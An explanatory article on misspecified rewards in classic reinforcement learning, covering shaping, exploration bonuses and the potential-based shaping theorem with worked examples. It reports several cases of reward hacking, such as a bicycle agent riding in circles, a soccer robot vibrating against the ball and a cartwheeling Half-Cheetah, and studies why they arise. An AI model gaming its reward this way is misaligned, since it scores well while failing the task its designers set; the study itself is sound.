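# Spurious and Misspecified Rewards in Classic Reinforcement Learning: Reward Shaping, Exploration Bonuses and Reward Hacking

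## Rewards, returns and how a reward signal can miss the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a workshop with a robot arm, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Because nobody shows the agent the right action, the designer has to express everything they want from it in the reward function, the rule that computes the rewards.

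Good reward functions are hard to write. Even when a designer knows exactly what counts as success, an agent rewarded only for success may learn nothing, because it never succeeds by accident. Extra rewards can help, but they also give the agent a way to earn reward without succeeding. Designers also make mistakes when writing reward functions. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied when extra rewards and mistakes leave the best behaviour unchanged, and when they produce agents that score well while doing the wrong thing.

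### The Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Many tasks stop when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the finish line or the loss of the last life, after which no more reward comes. One run from start to stop is an episode. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

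G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. It also makes an early reward worth more than a later one of the same size. One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step.

The value function V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. There may be several, but they all share the same value function V* and Q-function Q*, and Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

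Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a corridor of five cells. The two end cells are terminal, and the agent can step forward or back from the three between them, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Entering the far end gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stepping forward is worth 1 from s₃, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from s₂ and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from s₁. Stepping back is worth less in every cell: 0.81 from s₃, about 0.73 from s₂ and 0 from s₁, where it ends the episode at the wrong end.

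Choosing the discount factor γ is part of specifying the task, even in a world this small. The two directions from s₂ are equally good if γ = 0, because only the last step has any value, and also if γ = 1, because the agent can still reach the goal after a detour of any length.

### Visit counts

There is a second way to write the value of a policy, and it makes the effect of changing a reward much easier to see. Count how often a policy takes action a in state s over a whole run, with an occurrence at step t counting γᵗ instead of 1. The average of this total over runs is the policy's visit count for that state and action, written here d^π(s, a). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the identity

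J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · d^π(s, a)

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy from the start and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The identity is only a matter of regrouping. The return adds up rewards step by step; collect all the steps on which the same state-action pair occurs, and R(s, a) comes out as a common factor. In the corridor, an agent that starts in s₁ and always steps forward has visit counts of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for its three moves. Only the last move pays, so the policy's value is 0.81, as before.

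The visit counts depend on the environment and the policy, and the reward function only supplies the weights, so a policy's value is linear in reward. If a designer adds a second reward to the first, each policy's new value is its old value plus the value it earns from the added reward. The ranking of two policies reverses when the lower-valued policy's gain exceeds the other's by more than the original difference between their values.

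### How agents learn

An agent seldom knows the transition probabilities, so it has to learn from the steps it takes. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q*. After each step it moves one entry towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where η is a learning rate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and, with a small probability ε, a random one, a scheme known as ε-greedy exploration. The table converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

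DQN, the deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values from the pixels of a game screen. To keep training stable, the network learns from random samples of its last million transitions and takes its targets from an older copy of itself. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) added six published improvements to DQN. The resulting agent, also called Rainbow, matched DQN's best median score across 57 Atari games after 7 million frames of play and went on to beat every earlier agent in the comparison.

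Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) describes a loop in which the agent gathers a batch of experience with its current policy, then updates the policy in several passes over that batch, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected. Moving an action's probability more than about 20% above or below its old value within one round earns no further gain in the objective, so the policy changes in modest steps.

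### Sparse reward

All these methods need some reward to learn from. Suppose a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 1 enters the corridor with every estimate at zero. Until it first reaches the far end, every update has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimates don't change. When it first gets there, the value of the last step becomes 1. The next pass along the corridor sets the value of the step before it to 0.9, and the pass after that sets the value of the first step to 0.81.

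With three cells, random actions soon produce the first success. In a larger world they may never produce one if the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero, or some other constant, almost everywhere. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) gives a clear example, the "Blind Cliffwalk". The agent must choose correctly between two actions n times in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward comes after the last correct choice. A random sequence of actions succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten steps and one in a million for twenty.

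An agent can struggle to learn when its reward changes only after a long sequence of actions. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had an agent turn a string of n bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 on every step until the strings matched. DQN managed this only up to n = 13. They argue that standard methods are bound to fail above 40 bits because the agent will never see any reward other than −1. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must also carry out many actions before scoring the first points. Hessel and colleagues note that ε-greedy exploration works poorly in such cases because it varies single actions and has trouble finding a different long sequence of actions.

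So designers add reward. In the bit-flipping task, a natural choice is the negative squared distance between the current string and the target, which equals minus the number of wrong bits. Every flip then raises or lowers the reward, which removes the difficulty. Real tasks rarely have such an obvious measure. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite work on teaching a robot to stack one brick on another that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, each with a weight to tune.

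### Where the training reward departs from the true one

The true reward is the reward function that captures what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy reward is one the agent trains on in place of the true reward. Proxies are common. For example, Schaul and colleagues clipped every reward in their Atari experiments to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, so a 10-point prize and a 1,000-point prize counted the same.

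A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward only for cleaning the attic, although its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the reverse of the true ranking. A robot is reward hacking when it gains proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward or fails to deliver it. Skalse and colleagues also define reward hacking formally as a relation between two reward functions.

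Training rewards differ from true rewards in three main ways. One is that designers add shaping rewards to guide the agent, such as extra reward for getting closer to a goal. These rewards draw on the designer's knowledge of the task, which limits how good they can be.

Designers also add exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and shrink as those states become familiar. A bonus is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, while an extrinsic reward comes from the task. Computing a bonus doesn't require knowing where the goal is. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes such methods as directed exploration because they use what the agent has already seen to decide where it should go next, while undirected methods rely on random actions. A bonus doesn't help in the bit-flipping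 task, because forty bits make about a trillion states and no agent can visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

The remaining source is error, as when the designer leaves out a term, measures the wrong quantity or overlooks a fault in the simulator. The agent cannot tell the three sources apart, and all of them can supply spurious reward, which is reward the agent collects for something other than accomplishing the task.

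Two questions apply to every such departure. Does it change which policy is best? And does the learner end up somewhere else?

We can answer the first question with the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a small reward c each time the agent steps forward from s₁ to s₂, to encourage progress. Walking straight to the goal is now worth 0.81 + c. But the agent could also shuttle between s₁ and s₂ forever, collecting c on every second step. The discounted count of rewarded steps is then 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so shuttling is worth 5.26c. At c = 0.1, walking to the goal is still better, by 0.91 to 0.53. At c = 0.2, shuttling is better, by 1.05 to 1.01, and the best policy never finishes the task. Whether this added reward changes the best policy therefore depends on its size. Some additions are safe at any size. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if each state has a score,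 and the added reward is the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one, the set of optimal policies never changes. This property is called policy invariance.

The second question can have a different answer from the first. In the earlier example with c = 0.1, the goal is still the best thing to aim for, but a Q-learning agent that takes a random action one time in ten may discover the step with the added reward before it discovers the goal. If so, it will estimate a higher value for turning back, in s₂ and soon in s₃. It then steps forward from either cell only 5% of the time, so its chance of going straight from s₂ to the goal falls to 1 in 400. Without the added reward, its estimates would have been equal and it would have chosen at random, with a 1 in 4 chance of going straight to the goal. The convergence guarantee still holds, but it assumes unlimited training.

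Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide or lift an object to a target, and tried replacing the sparse reward, which signalled only success or failure, with several simple rewards based on distance to the target. Their agents could not solve any of the three tasks with any of these shaped rewards. With the sparse reward, agents solved the tasks almost completely once they also replayed each failed attempt as though the object's final position had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that shaping failed partly because the shaped reward measured something quite different from success, which depended on whether the object was within a set radius of the target at the end. They also suggest that it discouraged exploration by penalising every push in the wrong direction, and some agents learned not to touch the box. This is evidence against simple distance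 rewards more than against shaping in general, since, as they point out, successful work on hard manipulation tasks had used more elaborate reward functions.

Learners fall short of the optimum on sound rewards too, so Skalse and colleagues warn that an agent that has behaved well under a flawed reward may not have found the flaw yet. They mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. A stronger optimiser found a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator.

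## Rewards for progress and the loops they create

### From animal training to added reward

Rewarding partial progress comes from experimental psychology, where its name, shaping, goes back at least to B. F. Skinner's work of 1938. Skinner found that to train a rat to press a lever, the trainer had to reward any movement towards it, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Without these earlier rewards, the rat might take a very long time to press the lever at all.

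Shaping in this sense happens in stages. In *Shaping*, a lecture for computer science students, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The dog first earns a treat for going into the closet on command, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Once treats come only for picking up the slippers, the dog gains nothing by walking in and out of the closet.

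Roboticists took up the method in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour chosen in advance, and reported that results from simulation carried over smoothly to the real robots. They later worked with Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues on robots that explored, recharged their batteries and handled objects (*Incremental Robot Shaping*). The designer first breaks the target behaviour into simpler ones. The trainer can then teach each of these separately, followed by the connections between them, or teach the whole behaviour at once. In both cases, a "reinforcement program" scores what the robot does and provides the rewards.

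That program takes the place of the human trainer, and it can be wrong. Urzelai and colleagues point out that a trained robot may fail either because it has not learned what the program taught or because it has correctly learned the wrong thing from the program. They wanted the robot's final tests to distinguish these two cases.

Other researchers put the trainer's knowledge into the reward function itself. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, treated shaping as the design of a richer reward function. Groups of mobile robots learned to forage using "progress estimators", which gave a robot immediate positive or negative reward according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. Ten years later, Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defined shaping as adding artificial rewards to the task's own. The older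 sense of the word also remained in use. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, applied it to changes in the simulated world in which the agent learns.

The move from stages to added reward created a problem, because a fixed reward function keeps rewarding the early steps throughout training, whereas an animal trainer stops once the animal has mastered them. Constantly adjusting the rewards is practical with a pet or a child, but Parr doubts it would be with a robot. Laud describes shaping an animal as rewarding any action that brings it nearer the lever and penalising any that takes it further away or does nothing. Without the penalty, the agent still earns more by advancing than by standing still, so leaving it out can seem harmless.

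### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. The agent learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. A beginner that keeps falling over is very unlikely to reach such a distant goal by accident, so they added a reward for driving towards it. In their first experiments, they gave no penalty for driving away.

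The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle's distance from the goal varies between 950 and 1,050 metres. The agent gets 100 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap, then moves 100 metres away again without penalty. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, ten laps earn as much as riding the 1,000 metres to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

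Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal by using one neural network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer it. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this design as a hierarchy of reward signals, intended to separate the extra reward from the base task. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a narrower explanation for the circling, which was that the agent was not punished for driving away from the goal.

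Later tellings change the story somewhat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the agent as circling the goal, and compares it to a boat in a racing game that kept hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. In Parr's version the extra reward is for balancing, which would create a different problem. An agent that earns reward for every moment it stays upright may keep circling if turning towards the goal risks a fall, because the balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving.

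*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a robot soccer player that went wrong in a similar way, a case Parr retells. The robot was supposed to score goals, which a beginner rarely does, so its designers also rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score. Touching the ball is a sensible step towards a goal, and this loop involved no backward movement that a penalty could have discouraged. But the robot could repeat the touch with almost no effort, so the rewards for touching came to outweigh those for scoring.

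Parr notes that carefully balancing the sizes of the rewards might prevent both failures, but calls this tricky in practice. Marklund and colleagues quote a stricter view from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, that the reward signal is the wrong place for advice on how to reach a goal, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may achieve them without achieving the goal.

### Four states and a goal

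Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to an example small enough to work by hand. Four states are in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each step, forwards or backwards, has a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. There is no discounting. Going straight from the first state to the goal takes three steps at −1 and one at 100, for a total of 97.

To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to each forward move between the four states. A forward move is now worth +2 and a backward move is still worth −1, so a step forward and back again nets +1. The straight route now totals 106, but one round trip before heading for the goal raises the total to 107, and ten raise it to 116. An agent that shuttles for ever collects more than it could on any route that finishes. Making the goal more valuable doesn't help, because even with a million for the final step, one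 more round trip would still add 1 to the total.

Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this. A step back then gives a reward of −4, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

| Route from the first state | Task reward only | +3 forward | +3 forward, −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
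| Ten round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| Shuttling for ever | falls without limit | grows without limit | falls without limit |

With the charge in place, every route that reaches the goal earns exactly 9 more than it would on task reward alone. Getting from the first state to the fourth takes three more forward moves than backward ones, so the rewards and charges for any extra moves cancel. The agent still gets an immediate reward for each forward move, as shaping intends, but the added reward no longer makes one complete route better than another.

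A smaller bonus would also have been safe here. With a bonus of +1, the agent loses 1 on each round trip, and with +2 it breaks even. But these bonuses are safe because moving is penalized, and a designer who relies on that has to know the movement penalty for every loop the agent might find.

### When a loop pays

An added reward is exploitable when the agent can follow a closed loop, a series of moves that ends in the state where it began, and collect a positive total from the task's reward and the added reward combined. The bicycle's laps and the robot's touches are both such loops. Without discounting, the agent can earn more by repeating one such loop indefinitely than by finishing the task.

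Parr derives from this the condition that the added reward should sum to zero around every loop. This excludes loops that lose reward as well as loops that gain it, because either kind can bias the agent's choice between routes. Suppose there are two routes from A to B, and some way back. If each route followed by the way back sums to zero, the two routes must carry the same added reward, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one. If the sums differ, the added reward favours one route, which may not be the better one for the task. Ng and colleagues traced the known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this property, and their policy invariance theorem relies on a discounted form of it.

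Discounting makes the loops less dangerous but does not remove them. Suppose the four-state example, with its original bonus of +3 and no charge for going back, has a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Shuttling forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the best policy finishes the task. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106, so the best policy shuttles forever. Raising the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore make a harmless bonus harmful.

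Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a simplified version of the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in one corner and earned task reward only on reaching the opposite one. To encourage it to head that way, they added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, with no penalty for moves left or up. They trained agents with Sarsa for 100 episodes in each of 50 runs, with γ = 0.99. The agents with this bonus got worse as training went on, because they found a loop that let them collect the bonus repeatedly and stopped pursuing the goal. Stepping right and left forever earns a discounted total of about 50, while the bonuses along a direct route come to a little over 30, so the goal reward would have to exceed about 25 for the direct route to be worth more.

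The same kind of bonus did much less damage in their other test, in which the agent moved a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earned the bonus by moving the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. An agent stuck in a loop was doing roughly what the task required, since success meant keeping the pole up for as long as possible. The bonus still distorted the task, because holding the pole perfectly upright is an ideal solution but would earn no bonus.

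Some tasks have no end, and the agent returns to the start each time it succeeds. The route through the goal is then itself a loop, and the agent compares loops by their average reward per step. Marklund and colleagues study this case with three states. The agent begins in a common state, which it has only a small chance of leaving on each attempt. It then passes through a subgoal for a reward of −1, collects a large reward M at the goal and returns to the common state. It can also stay at the subgoal for any number of steps.

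If M = 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1%, going for the goal earns about 0.97 per step on average, while staying at the subgoal loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. If the designer instead rewards the subgoal with 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying there earns 5 per step and going on to the goal earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. At this ratio of rewards, staying earns more whenever the chance of leaving the common state is below 1 in 19. Marklund and colleagues argue that this failure is likely when the agent cannot visit the rewarding states often and can easily revisit a state that is valuable only as a step towards them.

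A designer can stop an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly by giving each bonus only once. The reward then depends on what the agent has already done, so the state has to include a record of the bonuses it has collected. An agent that collects a bonus and returns to its old position is then in a different state, so its path is no longer a loop in the state space.

### A bonus that pays only for improvement

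The bicycle reward belongs to a common type. Give each state s a score Φ(s) that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, and pay the agent whenever the score goes up:

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work out what this bonus pays around a loop. The agent ends with the score it started with, so the rises and the falls must be equal in total. The bonus pays for all of the rises and charges for none of the falls. One trip around the loop therefore earns half the total movement of the score, counting rises and falls alike:

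Σ F = ½ Σ |Φ(s′) − Φ(s)|

The bonus is positive for every loop on which the score changes. On the bicycle's 50-metre circle, the distance to the goal changes by a total of 200 metres per lap, and the bicycle is rewarded for the 100 metres that bring it closer. In the four-state example, scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 per round trip, and the penalties for the two steps reduce this to 1.

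If an agent forever repeats a loop of L steps, the discounted total is at most the bonus for one trip divided by 1 − γᴸ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar apply this to a small grid world in which the score is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Moving between neighbouring cells changes the score by at most 0.118. Going there and back takes six actions because the agent has to turn around twice. With γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever earns up to 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. None of their 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task.

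## Potential-based shaping: the formula, the proof and its conditions

The improvement bonus fails because it rewards every rise in a state's score and charges nothing for the falls. Potential-based shaping charges for the falls as well. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. The potential is usually a guess at how good the state is. A bad guess may slow the agent down, but it leaves the best policies as they were.

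### The theorem

The guarantee about the best policies comes from the 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, who also showed that no other form of added reward can promise the same in every environment. Let M be the original decision process and M′ the same process with F added to its reward. At the outset F can be any function of the state, the action and the next state. The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates:

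- Sufficiency: if some potential Φ gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then every optimal policy in M′ is also optimal in M.
- Necessity: if no such Φ exists, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no optimal policy in M′ is optimal in M.

The converse of the first half also holds, as Klassen notes, so M and M′ have exactly the same optimal policies. According to *Reward Shaping* (2023), a chapter of online notes, Porteus had established something similar in 1975 under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues proved it again and added the necessity half.

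### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) from the second step cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and the sum collapses like a telescope. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

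γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path.

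The four-state example from the previous section, with −1 for each step and 100 for the step into the goal, shows the cancellation at work. Let the discount factor now be γ = 0.9, and give the four states potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns shaping of 0.9 × (−6) − (−9) = 3.6. The next two earn 3.3 and 3, and the step into the goal earns 0. The discounted sum is

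3.6 + 0.9 × 3.3 + 0.81 × 3 = 9

which is minus the potential of the first state. Now let the agent step forward, go back to the start and only then head for the goal. The step back earns 0.9 × (−9) − (−6) = −2.1, so the shaping rewards are 3.6, −2.1, 3.6, 3.3, 3 and 0. Their discounted sum is again 9.

| Route from the first state | Task return | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 70.19 | 9 | 79.19 |
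| One round trip, then the goal | 54.95 | 9 | 63.95 |
| Shuttling forever | −10 | 9 | −1 |

The round trip earns 3.6 − 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.71, but it also delays the rest of the shaping by two steps. The 9 that the agent could have collected from the start is now worth only 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, a loss of exactly 1.71. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward under this scheme. Moves around a loop can earn positive shaping, but unlike in the bicycle example, the agent cannot raise its total by looping.

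The discount factor in the formula makes these amounts match. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward on every step. With the potentials above, the extra term is a small penalty for being far from the goal. With positive potentials, it rewards the agent for staying in good states. At γ = 0.9, the term adds 0.9 for every step the agent stays in a state with a potential of 9.

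### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

The second proof uses the values of actions and doesn't follow a run at all. Take the Bellman equation for the original process and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because it is the same number whichever action a′ the agent takes next. The result is

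Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward. This is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q* − Φ in the place of the Q-function. For γ below 1 the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal Q-function of the shaped process, Q′*, must be

Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. In the second state of the example, stepping forward is worth 79.1 and stepping back about 62.2. The potential there is −6, so shaping raises both values by 6.

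A learner usually stops somewhere short of the optimum, and a guarantee that covered only optimal policies would not help it much. But Klassen points out that the same identity holds for every policy π:

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

The potential cancels when we subtract a policy's return from the best return, so each policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in both processes. A policy trained to within 2 points of the best in the shaped process is also within 2 points of the best on the real task. The percentage shortfall can differ, however. In the table, one round trip lowers the agent's return by 15.24 with or without shaping, which leaves it with 78% of the best return on the real task but 81% of the best shaped return.

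*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a converse to the telescoping argument. If a change of reward shifts the returns of all runs starting from the same state by the same amount, it must be potential shaping. Some other changes, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, also preserve the ranking of policies, but they don't shift returns in this way.

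There is also a short argument based on visit counts, which *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) presents as a linear program. Under the shaping formula, each arrival in a state adds γ times its potential to the reward, and each departure subtracts the full potential. In a task that never ends, every visit to a state begins with an arrival, unless the run started there, and ends with a departure. After discounting, the additions and subtractions therefore cancel for any policy, however often it visits each state, except for the potential subtracted on first leaving the starting state.

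### What "necessary" means

The necessity half guarantees only that, for any given F without the potential form, there is at least one environment where F misleads the agent. F may still be harmless in the environment the designer cares about.

In the undiscounted version of the four-state example, for instance, a bonus of 1 for each forward move was not potential-based, but it was harmless because every move also carried a penalty of 1. Without that penalty, the bonus would make the agent move back and forth forever.

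To build a counterexample for any faulty F, take two states x and y and an end state, after which there is no more reward. From x, the agent can either go straight to the end or go there by way of y. Let Δ be the amount by which the shaping on the detour exceeds the shaping on the direct route:

Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, end) − F(x, end)

If Δ is zero for every choice of x and y, we can define Φ(s) as −F(s, end). Rearranging gives F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x), so F is potential-based. An F that is not potential-based must therefore have some pair of states for which Δ is not zero. Suppose Δ is positive, and let the direct route earn a task reward of Δ/2 and the detour nothing. On the task reward alone, the direct route is better by Δ/2. With F added, the detour is better by Δ/2, so the only optimal choice in the shaped process is wrong for the task. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with a task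 reward of |Δ|/2 on the detour and nothing on the direct route.

A counterexample is even easier to construct when F depends on the action. If two actions lead to the same next state and the one that F favours less has a slightly higher task reward, shaping can make the worse action optimal.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended both halves of the theorem to games with several players. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This holds even if each player has a different potential function.

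The counterexample depends on being free to choose the transitions, including a direct jump from any state to the end. In practice, designers know something about the transitions. Someone who builds a grid world knows that the agent can't leap across it, even without knowing where the walls are or how often a move will fail. Jenner and colleagues asked whether such partial knowledge allows other kinds of shaping, and found that it often does not. Their version of the theorem allows the designer to rule out some transitions in advance. It requires only that, wherever two different next states are possible, the agent could have a separate action for reaching each. That leaves enough uncertainty to build a counterexample for any F that isn't potential-based.

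More kinds of added reward can be safe when more is known about the task. Grześ observes that if the transition probabilities are known, an added reward is also safe when its average over next states is the same constant for every state and action. This works in tasks that never end. In others, a constant reward per step makes longer runs more or less attractive. Knowing the task reward can also be enough, as it was for the bonus of 1. Ng and colleagues allow for such cases in their abstract, where they write that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

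### Where the sum stops

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end of the run, and the proof works only if this term vanishes or is the same for every policy.

The potential has to be bounded. With a finite number of states it always is, but on an infinite state space the potential can grow as fast as γᴺ shrinks. Jenner and colleagues use the integers as an example, with an agent that starts at 0 and walks away from it forever in one direction or the other. The start and every state to its left have a potential of 0, and the n-th state to the right has a potential of 1/γⁿ. The first step to the right then earns γ × 1/γ − 0 = 1, and every other step earns 0. This F has the form of potential-based shaping, but it amounts to a bonus of 1 for going right, which would make going right optimal in any task where going left is better by less than 1.

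Terminal states cause more trouble in practice. Grześ gives an example with two goals, both one step from a starting state with a potential of 0. The first goal has no task reward but a potential of 1,000. The second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Reaching the first earns 1,000γ and reaching the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 900 and 109.

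This doesn't contradict the theorem for tasks that never end. Suppose the agent had to stay at a goal forever after reaching it, and at each step received the shaping reward for moving from the goal to itself. At the first goal, that reward is γ × 1,000 − 1,000, or −100 per step at γ = 0.9. Discounted to the start, these penalties total −900 and cancel the 900 that the agent received for arriving. When the program ends the episode at the goal, the agent avoids the penalties and keeps the 900.

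Grześ solves this by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that only moves the problem back by one state, because the states just before the goals can have different potentials too. According to Grześ, the 1999 paper covered shaping rewards inside the goal states but not what potential those states should have.

When the potential at the end is zero, the last step subtracts all the potential that the agent has built up. If the four states of the example had potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead, with 0 at the goal, the direct path would earn shaping rewards of 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and then −9. Their discounted sum is 0, as expected, because the first state has a potential of 0. But the step that completes the task now carries a penalty of 9. If the goal's reward were 5 instead of 100, the agent would receive −4 when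 it first succeeded. The best policy would still be to finish, but the learner would have to discover this despite the negative reward for finishing. Potentials that rise from −9 to 0 avoid this penalty.

Time limits need the same treatment. Many training programs stop a run after a fixed number of steps. The sum of shaping rewards then ends at the state the agent has reached, and if that state has a nonzero potential, some of that potential remains in the total. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero at the state where a run stops, though the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. The shaping reward for a move then depends on whether time is about to run out, so an agent that cannot observe the time remaining cannot predict that reward.

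The mistake can also change the outcome of a game. Grześ considers two players who must coordinate for two steps to reach a payoff of 10 or 9, and who get −10 if they choose badly. If the game stops after the second step and the −10 outcome has a large enough potential, it becomes a new equilibrium for both players to head for that outcome.

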